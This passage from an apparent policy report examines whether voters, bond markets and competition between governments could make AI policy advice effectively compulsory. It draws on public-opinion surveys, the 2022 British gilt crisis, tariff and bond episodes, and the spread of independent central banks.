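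This is a problem for Shulman's argument, which needs one recommendation that everybody can see. A politician can't look reckless for defying the AI if she can easily get it to agree with her. The columnist Lim (2026) observes in *Stop saying these things about AI* that regular users know how easily they can get the opposite conclusion by changing a premise, switching models or trying again. A public adviser could avoid this by answering one fixed question, but then the parties would fight over the wording. One side would have preferred "May the investigators attend?" and the other "Should the investigators attend?"

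Lee doesn't appear to have lost much support over the dispute, despite a week of jokes from the opposition. Gallup Korea put his approval at 39% in the week before the post (Park, 2026, *Lee's approval stuck in the high 30s*) and at 39% again in the week after it. Another pollster, Realmeter, recorded a fall of 2 points to 35.3% in the week of the post, about the size of its margin of error. It attributed the fall to several causes, including lower share prices, a shortage of rental housing, threats from North Korea, and the president's social media remarks (Park's report on the Realmeter poll has the full list). In Gallup's later poll, people who disapproved of Lee complained most about housing.

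### From Stockholm to the ballot box

Sweden had a milder version of the same argument in August 2025. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what other countries had done, or whether the government should be thinking the exact opposite. This is about as cautious as consulting AI can be, and a good civil servant would do something similar for him. He still drew criticism, including from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT."

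A few campaigns have asked voters to support a role for AI in political decisions, with poor results. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to use an AI system to gather residents' views and to vote in Parliament as the residents directed. He got 179 votes. That summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the city's decisions, and won about 3% of the primary vote. In 2022, Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose programme came from a language model, failed to collect enough signatures to appear on the ballot.

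These results don't prove much, because unknown candidates without a party usually lose and the AI systems involved were far weaker than those of late 2026. In Japan, Team Mirai, a party founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, won its first seat in the upper house in 2025. It uses AI to collect and sort voters' comments on its policies, and its human members decide how to respond. Voters may well find this easier to accept than letting an AI choose the policies.

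### AI as adviser and AI as decider

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents in both countries were more willing to let AI help members of parliament make better decisions than to let it make decisions in their place. The British were especially hostile to AI making the decisions, and nearly half of them did not support using it even to help. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), by the same researchers, found people in both countries relatively open to AI in routine administration.

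Experiments show the same pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Starke and Lünich asked 572 people to judge European Union budget decisions made by politicians alone, by politicians working with AI, or by AI alone. Respondents rated input legitimacy (whether citizens have a say), throughput legitimacy (whether the process is fair and open), and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). Politicians alone did best on input legitimacy. On the other two, respondents saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI, but they tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

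A newer experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), repeated the comparison with 1,205 Germans for decisions about where to build wind turbines. Human decisions again had a slight advantage on input and no detectable advantage on process or results. The researchers also told some respondents that the energy supply was a matter of national security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but this made no statistically significant difference to how people judged the use of AI. If the result holds more widely, a government under pressure from foreign rivals can't count on an emergency to make voters more comfortable with AI advice.

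Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues reached a compatible result in three studies of British respondents, published in 2024. The respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, human experts or citizens, and preferred that it advise these groups rather than decide by itself.

Public caution about AI in politics varies by country. When IE University in Madrid surveyed 11 countries in 2021, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Spain the figure was 66%, while 69% of Britons were against it. Support may reflect distrust of parliamentarians more than trust in algorithms, but Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted their government were more likely to accept AI in politics, which suggests otherwise.

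People worry about AI in government partly because they fear a loss of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in Britain. Each read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments, done either by people alone or with help from AI. Some descriptions mentioned only the benefits of AI, while others added a paragraph about a drawback, such as the government becoming unable to manage without it.

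Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the description mentioned dependence on AI, trust fell below its level in the human version. The average rating for lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43, and the share of people who rated it above the midpoint rose from 45.4% to 81.6%.

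The method partly explains the size of the effect. Respondents had just spent at least 30 seconds reading a warning with no opposing view, whereas voters in a real campaign would hear both sides while thinking about other things. The experiment also dealt with individual cases, where people may worry about their own tax bill, rather than policy advice. Still, once someone describes it to them, most people seem to dislike the kind of dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues predict in their account of how people lose control to AI.

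Voters may have trouble recognising when competition has forced their government to follow AI advice. In surveys, "AI advises and politicians decide" describes who has the formal authority. A government that is forced by competition to follow AI advice still fits that description, so it could truthfully claim to have the arrangement that voters prefer. Public hostility to AI deciders would stop a government from legally handing power to a machine, but it would do much less to stop AI advice from becoming compulsory in practice.

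### Does distrust restrain leaders or make them secretive?

Leaders who know that voters distrust AI can use it less or stop mentioning it. Parliamentary documents offer some evidence that leaders stop mentioning it. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained software to tell human writing from AI writing. For Swedish, they used 1,400 motions (formal proposals by members of parliament) from before chatbots were common and 1,400 versions that a language model wrote from summaries of those motions. They then ran the software on newer motions.

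| Parliamentary session | Motions flagged as a whole | Motions with at least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

ChatGPT did not exist in the first of these sessions, so the 1.0% is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. Allowing for false alarms, AI probably wrote part of about one motion in twelve by 2025–26. In written statements to the British parliament, the share with a flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5% in the first four months of 2026. The researchers searched the texts in both languages for the names of chatbots and related terms, and found no statement that anyone had used AI. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026), an article based on a university press release, reports that they also found no large differences between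 parties.

Politicians can write with AI without deferring to it. A member who has campaigned for a bypass for ten years may ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a motion, and the policy is still hers. She may not have mentioned the chatbot because, as with a spellchecker, it didn't occur to her to do so. The study therefore shows that politicians very rarely disclose their use of AI, but it doesn't show that they are hiding who makes their decisions.

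Some politicians and their staff tell pollsters they rely on AI for more than wording. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reported that 27% of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their perspective. A survey by AAPC (2026), the professional association of American political consultants, found that the share of members using AI for work at least daily rose from 34% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. A president who never uses a chatbot may still get AI advice through staff or consultants.

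Lee and Trump show why a leader might keep quiet about using AI. Lee posted his exchange, which gave his opponents a week of material. Trump refused to explain how he uses AI, which left his opponents with little to quote. Suppose a prime minister loses 2 points of support if she follows AI advice openly, and 5 points if she does so secretly and someone finds out. On average, she then loses less support by keeping it secret unless the chance of exposure is above 40%.

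In March 2025, the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. The disclosure was embarrassing, but he became business secretary that September. Other leaders might conclude from his case that getting caught does little damage to a career, at least if the questions are harmless.

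So distrust probably leads politicians to hide their use of AI more than it stops them from using it, although the evidence is stronger for drafting and research than for major decisions. But distrust also forced both Lee's office and Kristersson's to insist that the AI was not in charge, and a politician who has said this in public will find it harder to sign whatever the system recommends.

Secrecy would also change how competition works. The officials Shulman describes can defend themselves by pointing to the AI's recommendation, but a minister can't do that if she has hidden it. Voters also can't punish her for overriding advice they don't know about, so fear of blame gives her little reason to follow it. Competition over results could still give her a reason, because a government that secretly took better advice would still have the better economy or army. But its rivals would find it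 harder to copy a method they couldn't see, and outsiders would have no record of overrides to learn from.

### Will people get used to it?

If distrust comes mostly from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people use AI themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 election, and LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) reports that such use has been growing.

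Pickering and colleagues found that people who felt able to use AI were more supportive of it in parliament, while people who feared it were less supportive. Younger people were also generally more supportive. Familiarity with AI may reduce distrust, but people who already like AI are also more likely to learn to use it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years, or give a random group lessons and see whether their opinions changed.

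Wuttke and colleagues expect what they call "failure by success". AI first gains support by making services faster. Governments then use it more and lose the staff who could do the work without it, and citizens who liked the faster services begin to notice that nobody can reverse the change. The experiment is consistent with this, because people trusted government more when they heard about the benefits and much less when they also heard about the dependence. But different people saw each description at a single point in time, so the experiment did not track how anyone's trust changed. In real life, the disappointment might never come, or might come only after a scandal.

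Voters who use chatbots every day may also become quite relaxed about AI in a ministry but harder to persuade with a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Lee's opponents could respond within hours because they used Gemini too and knew that a different question would get a different answer. A leader who wanted to rely on such a screenshot would first have to show voters what she had typed.

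## Do financial markets force governments into the same policies?

Investors who lend to a government can reassess it on any working day, while voters judge it only every few years. If investors charged higher interest to governments that ignored good advice, they could in effect force governments to follow it much faster than elections could. Writers on globalisation made a similar claim in the 1990s, arguing that open capital markets left every government with much the same policies. The evidence since then supports them on deficits, inflation and company tax rates, but much less on other policies.

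### How investors make a government retreat

Governments borrow by selling bonds, which investors can trade. A bond that pays £4 a year forever yields 4% if it costs £100 and 5% if it costs £80. When investors lose confidence in a government, they sell its bonds, so the price falls and the yield rises. The government still pays £4 a year on the old bond, but it must offer at least 5% to sell a similar new one. Foreign investors may also take their money out of the country, which lowers the value of the currency and makes imports more expensive. The central bank may then raise interest rates to contain inflation.

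How much a rise in yields costs a government depends on how soon it has to replace its old bonds. For example, a country with a national income of £1,000 billion might have a debt of £950 billion and run a deficit of £30 billion a year. If a tenth of the original debt falls due each year, the government has to borrow £95 billion to repay it and £30 billion to cover the deficit, or £125 billion in total. If yields rise by one percentage point and stay there, it pays an extra £1.25 billion in interest in the first year. In the second year it pays an extra £2.5 billion, because it has borrowed another £125 billion at the higher yield.

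The table compares this government with one that has the same debt and deficit but must replace half its debt in the first year and the other half in the second. Both governments cover the extra interest by raising taxes or cutting spending.

| Year after a one-point rise | Extra interest, a tenth of debt due each year | Extra interest, half of debt due each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.25 billion | £5.05 billion |
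| 2 | £2.5 billion | £10.1 billion |
| 5 | £6.25 billion | £11 billion |
| 10 | £12.5 billion | £12.5 billion |

The first government has several years to change course or wait for yields to fall, while the second has to find 1% of national income by its second year.

Britain's debt is about 95% of national income. The interest costs more than £110 billion a year, more than the country spends on education, as Lyon reported in *The bond market's guide to appeasing the bond market* (2026). Voters feel a rise in yields too. American mortgage rates rose along with government yields in 2026, according to Choe and Rugaber's *An alarmed bond market gets the Trump administration to act again* (2026). A government may therefore drop a policy that raises yields long before its own interest bill has grown much.

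### The golden straitjacket and Rodrik's trilemma

In *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), the journalist Thomas Friedman used the term "golden straitjacket" for a set of economic rules that he said investors enforce on governments. The rules, excerpted on Carleton College's website, include low inflation, a balanced or nearly balanced budget, a smaller bureaucracy, lower tariffs, privatised industries and open capital markets. Friedman called these investors the Electronic Herd and wrote, in another excerpt on the site, that the herd "votes every minute of every hour of every day". He thought countries that followed the rules would grow richer, but that their political parties would end up offering nearly the same policies, like a choice between Pepsi and Coke.

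His argument has the same structure as the one about AI advice. Any country is free to refuse the rules, but those that refuse fall behind, so in practice there is only one way to govern.

The economist Dani Rodrik treated the straitjacket as one of three possible outcomes. Rodrik (2000), in *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?*, argued that a country can have at most two of the following: full integration into the world economy, a nation-state that makes its own laws, and mass politics, in which everyone can vote and governments respond to organised groups. This is his trilemma:

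- With integration and the nation-state, mass politics has to shrink, because laws must suit investors. This is the golden straitjacket.
- With integration and mass politics, politics has to move to a world level. Rodrik called this global federalism.
- With the nation-state and mass politics, integration has to stay limited, as it did for about three decades after the Second World War, when governments could restrict the movement of capital.

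Rodrik expected the straitjacket to shield central banks and budget authorities from political debate. Bertram (2010), in *Rodrik’s trilemma and the OBR*, connected this to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Britain was then setting up to publish independent forecasts of the public finances. Bertram also had a reservation about the trilemma, which was that democracy and sovereignty don't conflict with globalisation if they only mean regular elections and legal independence. That is true, but the distinction between formal and real authority applies here too. A country in the straitjacket keeps its elections and legal powers but can no longer use them to make some of the choices it once did.

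The trilemma applies to complete integration, and Rodrik thought the world was nowhere near it. For example, investors still kept most of their money in their own countries. He bet on global federalism within a century, but thought that a protectionist backlash or a general submission to the straitjacket was more likely over the next 20 years. The American tariffs of 2025 look like such a backlash.

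Governments can also reduce the pressure from financial markets by limiting how money crosses their borders. Comelli and Perfeito Da Silva's *Who the welfare state protects shapes a country’s financial openness* finds that countries whose welfare states protect workers can keep their financial borders open, while those that spend mainly on pensioners still control the movement of money.

### What investors watch

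Garrett (1998), in *Economic Policy*, found that left-wing and right-wing governments in industrialised democracies grew less alike in most kinds of taxing and spending as capital became more mobile between 1966 and 1990. If Friedman were right, they should have become more alike. Where left-wing parties and trade unions were strong, governments redistributed more, and this relationship grew stronger as trade and capital flows increased. Garrett attributes this to workers exposed to foreign competition, who want more protection and vote for parties that offer it.

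Markets did impose some limits. Garrett's *Global Markets and National Politics* reports that countries with large public sectors avoided capital flight and higher interest rates when they raised enough revenue to fund their spending. This suggests that investors were more concerned about government borrowing than about the size of the public sector.

William Roberts Clark disputes part of this. He finds that financial integration neither widened nor narrowed the differences between parties, because left and right parties had always managed the economy in similar ways to stay in office. If so, Friedman was right that the parties were as alike as Pepsi and Coke, but wrong about the cause. On either account, open markets did not make the parties more alike.

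For *Room to Move* (2000), the political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed people who traded government bonds and analysed what determined interest rates across rich democracies. Investors reacted strongly to inflation and the overall budget deficit but paid little attention to how a government divided its spending or regulated its labour market, which explains why they leave governments so much room to choose their own policies. In *Governments and the Markets*, she calls investors' influence in rich countries "strong but narrow".

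Poorer countries had less freedom. Investors there worried that the government might not repay at all, so they looked at many more of its policies and at who was likely to win the next election. In a rich country, default was so unlikely that traders had little reason to study the school budget.

Even the few measures that investors watch don't fully determine the interest rate a government pays. In May 2026, Britain's debt was 94% of national income, compared with 116% in France, 123% in the United States and 137% in Italy, yet Britain paid the highest rate of the four, as Dunn noted in *How to placate the bond markets* (2026). Investors must have been considering something else, perhaps expected inflation.

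Governments have converged much more on company taxes. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008). The average headline rate fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. When other countries cut their rates by one point, a typical country cut its own by about 0.7 points, though only where capital could move freely. Rates kept falling until 2021, when many governments agreed on a minimum rate for large multinationals.

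A headline tax rate is easy to compare, and a company can move its profits to a country with a lower one. Governments competed hardest on this rate, which was the part of the tax that companies could see most easily. Revenue from company taxes has held up much better than the rates, partly because governments removed deductions as they cut rates.

### Britain in September 2022

On 23 September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year and planned to pay for them by borrowing. He did not publish a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility alongside them. The yield on 30-year British government bonds rose from about 3.8% on 22 September to about 5% by 27 September. The pound briefly fell to a record low against the dollar.

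Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices much worse. Many had bought gilts with borrowed money to protect themselves against falls in interest rates. Suppose a fund owns £100 of gilts, bought with £70 of borrowed money and £30 of its own. A rise in yields of this size lowers the price of a long gilt by roughly a fifth, so the gilts are now worth £80 and the fund's own stake falls to £10. To bring its stake back to 30% of the gilts' value, the fund has to find cash elsewhere or sell about £47 of gilts to repay debt. Many funds had to sell at the same time, which lowered prices again and forced further sales.

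On 28 September, the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and his successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. By the end of the month, the yield on 10-year gilts, which had risen from 3.5% to 4.5%, was back near 3.5%.

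The bond market punished Truss's government for ignoring economists more quickly than any election has punished a British government for doing so. But researchers at the Bank of England attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling by pension funds. The same budget might have done Truss much less damage if those funds had borrowed less, so the size of the market reaction is a poor guide to how bad the policy was.

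The budget also fits Friedman's theory badly. Truss wanted lower taxes and lighter regulation, which Rodrik lists among the policies governments adopt to win investors' confidence. Investors objected because the tax cuts widened the deficit. One of her concessions was to let the company tax rate rise from 19% to 25%, so the bond market pushed up a tax rate that competition for companies was pushing down.

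Brexit probably did far more economic damage than Kwarteng's tax cuts, most of which never took effect. Yet government borrowing became cheaper the day after the 2016 referendum, even as the pound fell sharply and made Britons poorer. The 10-year gilt yield fell from about 1.4% to 1.1% because investors expected the Bank of England to cut interest rates and wanted safe assets.

### The American tariff pause of April 2025

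President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country on 2 April 2025, when the 10-year Treasury yield was about 4.2%. The yield first fell to around 4%, since frightened investors usually buy Treasuries. Then investors began to sell, and by the early hours of 9 April the yield had reached 4.5%. That afternoon, Trump paused the higher tariffs for 90 days for every country except China. He told reporters he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy".

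Share prices had also fallen by more than a tenth in a week, and business leaders were lobbying him, so bonds may not have been decisive. He also gave up less than Truss did. He kept a 10% tariff on most imports, raised the rate on Chinese goods, and left American tariffs higher than at any time since the 1930s. Two days after the pause, the 10-year yield was back at about 4.5%, but he did not retreat again that week.

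### The sell-off of 2026

In 2026, investors demanded higher yields from nearly every large government at once. Choe and Rugaber report that the 10-year Treasury yield rose from 3.97% before the Iran war began in late February to more than 4.70% in August. The 30-year yield passed 5.3%, its highest since 2007, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026).

On 19 August, the US Treasury said it would more than double its buybacks of its own debt. Long-term yields fell briefly, then rose again. The 10-year yield was 4.78% by 1 September (The Irish Times, *Bond sell-off accelerates globally amid inflation fears*, 2026), and a month later it was at its highest since 2002 (The Irish Times, *Global bond sell-off pushes 10-year Treasury yield to highest since 2002*, 2026).

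The administration clearly felt the pressure and responded by changing how it managed its debt. The announcement did nothing about the war or the size of the deficit. A large country that borrows in its own currency can try several such measures before it has to give up a policy it cares about.

It's also unclear what investors were reacting to. Blakeley (2026), in *Who's afraid of the bond vigilantes?*, argues that they feared inflation from disrupted oil supplies and weren't reacting to overspending. Choe and Rugaber also list government debt as a cause. If Blakeley is mostly right, a government that had followed excellent budget advice would still have paid more to borrow.

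In Britain, the government changed course before any market backlash. John Healey, who became chancellor in July 2026, almost immediately tried to reassure gilt investors, according to Lyon. His October budget put off the big decisions and avoided a backlash, as Norman reported in *Healey avoids bond market backlash with ‘placeholder Budget’* (2026). A fund manager writing in Investment Week's *M&G Investments’ Andrew Chorlton* (2026) thought bond investors had got what they wanted. A new chancellor might have delayed those decisions anyway, but fear of another crisis like the one in 2022 probably contributed. The 10-year gilt yield was then 5.3%, well above its level when Truss's budget collapsed. A gradual rise in yields over years seems easier for a government to survive than a sudden jump that everyone can trace to one speech.

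Obeying investors can also anger voters. *Vigilantes versus vandals* (Coggan, 2026) describes governments caught between bond markets and angry voters, and traces that autumn's protests in France partly to dilapidated schools and a shortage of teachers. France already collects more than 43% of national income in tax, and its ministers can't easily repair the schools without angering investors by borrowing more or voters by raising taxes.

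### Would investors enforce an AI's recommendations?

Investors could plausibly enforce AI advice on the few things they already watch. The finance minister from the first section prefers a deficit of 3% of national income, but her AI adviser recommends 2.4%. In the imaginary country with £1,000 billion of income, overriding the advice every year gives her an extra £6 billion a year to spend. If investors respond by charging an extra quarter of a percentage point, she pays about £0.3 billion more interest in the first year and £1.6 billion more in the fifth, so she may well think it worthwhile. If they charge an extra full point, the additional interest reaches £6.25 billion in the fifth year, which is more than the £6 billion she gains. If half of her debt were due each year, the interest would exceed the gain in the second year.

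Investors who used AI might watch more policies than they do now, though this is an inference from Mosley's findings and nobody appears to have tested it. Traders ignored most policies in rich countries partly because studying them took time, and an AI system can read every bill before a parliament as soon as it appears. But traders also ignored these policies because they made little difference to repayment, and reading them faster wouldn't change that.

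Investors would probably watch pension reform more closely than most policies, because it affects public debt for decades. Suppose cancelling a planned rise in the pension age would eventually add 10% of national income to the debt. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that interest rates rise by about 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of debt relative to national income, so rates should end up about 0.2 points higher. Investors with good AI forecasts might demand part of that increase on the day of the announcement. A politician who panders on pensions would then face consequences much sooner than voters could impose them, but even the full 0.2 points would cost the imaginary country with long-dated debt only £0.25 billion in the first year. A prime minister who expects to win an election by leaving the pension age alone would gladly accept that cost.

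If many investors relied on the same AI model, they might also all sell at once, as the pension funds did. The penalty for overriding the advice would then depend partly on how investors had arranged their own finances, and a small departure could occasionally bring down a government.

Investors could come to watch an AI's published recommendations. The OBR is a partial precedent. It makes forecasts rather than recommendations, but when Kwarteng announced his mini-budget without an OBR forecast, many investors took this as a sign that the numbers were bad. A 2024 law requires the Treasury to request an OBR assessment before announcing large permanent changes to tax or spending. An AI system that published a recommended deficit before every budget might gain the same standing, especially if traders expected other traders to react to it.

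Financial markets might also ignore AI policy advice. In August 2011, the rating agency Standard & Poor's took away the United States' top credit rating for the first time. Investors were worried about the world economy and bought more Treasuries, which were still the safest thing to buy. The 10-year yield fell from about 2.6% to 2.2% within a week, so the downgrade put little pressure on the government.

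Investors would also choose which advice to enforce based on their own interests. They want governments to repay them in money that has kept its value. An adviser working for the public might recommend borrowing heavily in a recession to keep people in work, while the bondholders' own AI systems forecast higher inflation and recommended selling. If the bondholders sold, the government would pay a higher yield for following its adviser than for overriding it.

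## What does the spread of independent central banks show?

Since the late 1980s, many governments have given control of interest rates to central banks that they can't legally instruct. This is the closest precedent for what writers on AI predict, because elected politicians handed important decisions to experts, and some did so partly to please investors. But the economic argument for independence had little to do with experts knowing more than politicians.

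### Why a government would tie its own hands

The argument concerns time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to promise is no longer the best to carry out once people believe the promise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in 1983.

Companies and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for companies and they hire more people. A government facing an election would like the extra hiring, but it happens only if the inflation is a surprise.

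Suppose a government gains 4 points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and loses 4 points for each percentage point by which it falls short. Because inflation is also harmful, the government loses points equal to half the square of the inflation rate, so it loses 8 points at 4% inflation. The table gives the government's total score.

| | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
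|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | +8 |
| People expect 4% | −16 | −8 |

The government does better by delivering 4% inflation, whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4% and the government scores −8. It would have scored 0 if it could have promised 0%, been believed, and kept the promise.

Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 solution was to appoint a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and let her decide. If she counts the harm from inflation double, she will choose 2% inflation, and people will expect 2%. The score by the government's original measure is then −2 instead of −8. A banker who cared only about inflation would deliver 0%, but she would do nothing for jobs in a recession, so Rogoff's ideal banker still gives employment some weight.

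Rogoff's central banker gets better results because she has slightly different goals from the government and nobody can overrule her. She doesn't need to know anything the government doesn't. Even very good AI advice wouldn't solve the government's credibility problem if a minister were free to refuse it. If the system recommended 0% inflation and the minister could still choose 4%, people would expect 4%. The minister could benefit from the advice only by giving the system formal authority or by making it so politically damaging to override that nobody expected her to do so. A government might therefore want AI advice to be effectively binding, at least on matters where voters and investors doubt its promises.

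### Does independence lower inflation?

In the best-known study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth or higher unemployment. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent.

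Critics replied that a country that hates inflation may both keep it low and choose an independent central bank, without the bank causing the low inflation. Fernández-Albertos (2015) reviews this dispute in *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* and considers it unresolved. Even Germany, which reformers usually cited as the model, is an uncertain example, because its employers and unions coordinated their wage agreements. That coordination probably did more to keep prices stable than the central bank could have done alone.

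Central banks may also be less independent in practice than in law. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues found that independence lowered inflation most in countries with moderate limits on their leaders' power. Leaders who faced weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits already had fairly sound policy. Government spending rose in some countries where reform lowered inflation, perhaps because politicians who had lost one way of winning favour turned to another.

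*Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (Bodea and Hicks, 2015) compared democracies and dictatorships among 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. Legal independence restrained inflation more reliably in democracies, where leaders find it harder to interfere with the bank because an opposition can expose them. Other estimates for developing countries are more favourable, with independence lowering inflation by 1 to 6 percentage points in most of them.

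Independence therefore probably lowers inflation in many countries. But researchers were still arguing about this long after most of the reforms had passed, so good evidence can't be the only reason governments adopted them.

### Why did independence spread?

Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, scores the central bank laws of 155 countries for independence from 1923 to 2023. The average score changed little until the late 1980s and then rose steadily until 2010. Romelli counts 279 reforms that increased independence and 91 that reduced it. By 2023, central banks in low-income countries had about as much legal independence on average as those in high-income countries. Much of this catch-up came from a single reform in 2010, when the score of the Central Bank of West African States, which serves eight countries, rose from 0.36 to 0.81 out of 1.

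*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries since 1970 and finds 441 laws that changed a central bank's independence. The overall trend is again towards more independence, but Garriga stresses that many reforms in the past two decades have reduced it. The countries missing from earlier datasets also tend to have less independent banks, so those datasets probably made independence look more widespread than it was.

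Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four ways in which one country's policy can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Their article, *Introduction*, opens a journal symposium on the spread of liberal policies and explains how researchers could test for each.

Coercion means that a powerful country or institution changes the incentives of a weaker one until it gives in. If coercion explains a reform, the countries that adopt it should depend on a country or institution that wants it. Many of the countries that made their central banks independent did. The International Monetary Fund made central bank reform a condition of some of its loans, and the 1992 Maastricht Treaty required countries to make their central banks independent before they could adopt the euro.

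Under competition, a government changes its policy without being ordered to, because it fears losing investment or exports to a rival that has already changed its own. Simmons and colleagues note that this can happen even if the new policy has no real benefits, as long as investors believe it does. They also warn that an open economy is not in itself evidence of competition. A proper test has to show that a country responds to its actual rivals, such as countries with similar credit ratings.

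There is some evidence that competition between countries helped spread independent central banks. Sylvia Maxfield argued in *Gatekeepers of Growth* (1997) that governments made their central banks independent to signal to foreign investors that they would manage the economy soundly. Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén (2005) found that countries more exposed to trade and foreign capital were more likely to grant independence, especially if they had economic ties to countries that had already done so. Competition could explain that result, but officials in countries that trade with each other also meet and share ideas, which could explain it too.

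*International finance and central bank independence* (Bodea and Hicks, 2015) examines the spread of independence and its effect on the flow and cost of capital. Garriga cites it as evidence that financial markets rewarded independence, and that a country's level of independence tends to follow the average in its region. But Garriga's earlier thesis, *Determinants of Central Bank Independence in Developing Countries* (2010), found that developing countries that needed capital responded by increasing independence, while in developed countries the need for capital had the opposite effect. This resembles Layna Mosley's finding that bond investors examine many more policies in poor countries than in rich ones.

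Learning means that governments change their minds because they have seen a policy succeed or fail elsewhere. If they learned about central banks, good results in the first countries to reform should have made others more likely to follow. Fernández-Albertos reports that Covadonga Meseguer tested this for several policies and found that learning could explain why governments opened up trade and sold state companies, but not why they made central banks independent.

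Emulation means copying what respected countries or experts regard as proper, without being able to tell whether it works. McNamara (2002) argues that central bank independence spread this way. In her view, the inflation problem it was meant to solve was less severe than its supporters claimed, and the link between independence and better results was doubtful. She argues that political leaders chose independence in uncertain times because it made them look responsible. Guy Debelle, later deputy governor of Australia's central bank, was writing a doctoral thesis on the subject at MIT in 1994 while Adam Posen wrote another at Harvard. Debelle recalled in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* that independence was then "all the rage". Finance ministries that hired economists from such universities would have heard much the same advice from all of them.

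Domestic politics also mattered. Margaret Thatcher refused to make the Bank of England independent, partly because she thought it would make voters less afraid of a Labour government. Labour made the Bank independent soon after winning the 1997 election. Fernández-Albertos describes one account in which this reduced arguments within the party and reassured powerful outside interests, giving ministers more freedom in other areas of economic policy. A government might similarly defer to an AI system on the budget deficit so that investors and newspapers would not pressure it over schools.

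None of these explanations involves governments losing office. Researchers haven't shown that governments that kept control of interest rates were replaced by rivals who promised to give up that control. Outside pressure seems to have mattered most in countries that needed loans or foreign investment, or wanted to join the euro, while professional fashion helps explain why so many others chose the same reform. AI advice could spread for similar reasons. For example, a lender might require a heavily indebted government to publish an AI system's budget recommendation and explain any departure from it.

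But about a quarter of the reforms in Romelli's data reduced central bank independence. Some were small, such as changes to the central bank's role in supervising other banks. Still, a policy is not effectively compulsory if governments can repeatedly weaken it and stay in office.

### Turkey and the United States

Turkey is an unusually clear example of a government overriding expert advice. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while almost all economists think the opposite. Between July 2019 and March 2021 he dismissed three central bank governors. From September 2021, the bank cut rates while prices were already rising quickly.

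| Month | Central bank's interest rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 19% | 19% |
| December 2021 | 14% | 36% |
| October 2022 | 10.5% | 86% |
| May 2023 | 8.5% | 40% |
| March 2024 | 50% | 69% |

Energy prices rose almost everywhere in 2022, but inflation in the euro area peaked at less than 11%. Turkey's central bank still had formal authority to choose its own policy, but it lacked real authority. Pessimists about AI expect ministers to end up in the same position.

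Erdoğan still won the presidential election of May 2023, with 52% of the vote in the second round. Voters had other things to consider, including a divided opposition and an earthquake that had killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey that February. He had also softened the effect of inflation. The minimum wage roughly tripled between December 2021 and January 2023, and a new law let about two million people retire early.

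Days after winning the election, Erdoğan appointed a finance minister whom investors trusted, and the central bank began raising interest rates. Turkey's net foreign reserves had just turned negative, so it could not have supported its currency for much longer. He changed policy because of the threat of a currency crisis, not because of pressure from voters. In March 2024, with rates at 50% and inflation still high, his party lost the popular vote in local elections to the main opposition party. If inflation was the reason, voters punished him for ignoring economists' advice only after he had begun to follow it.

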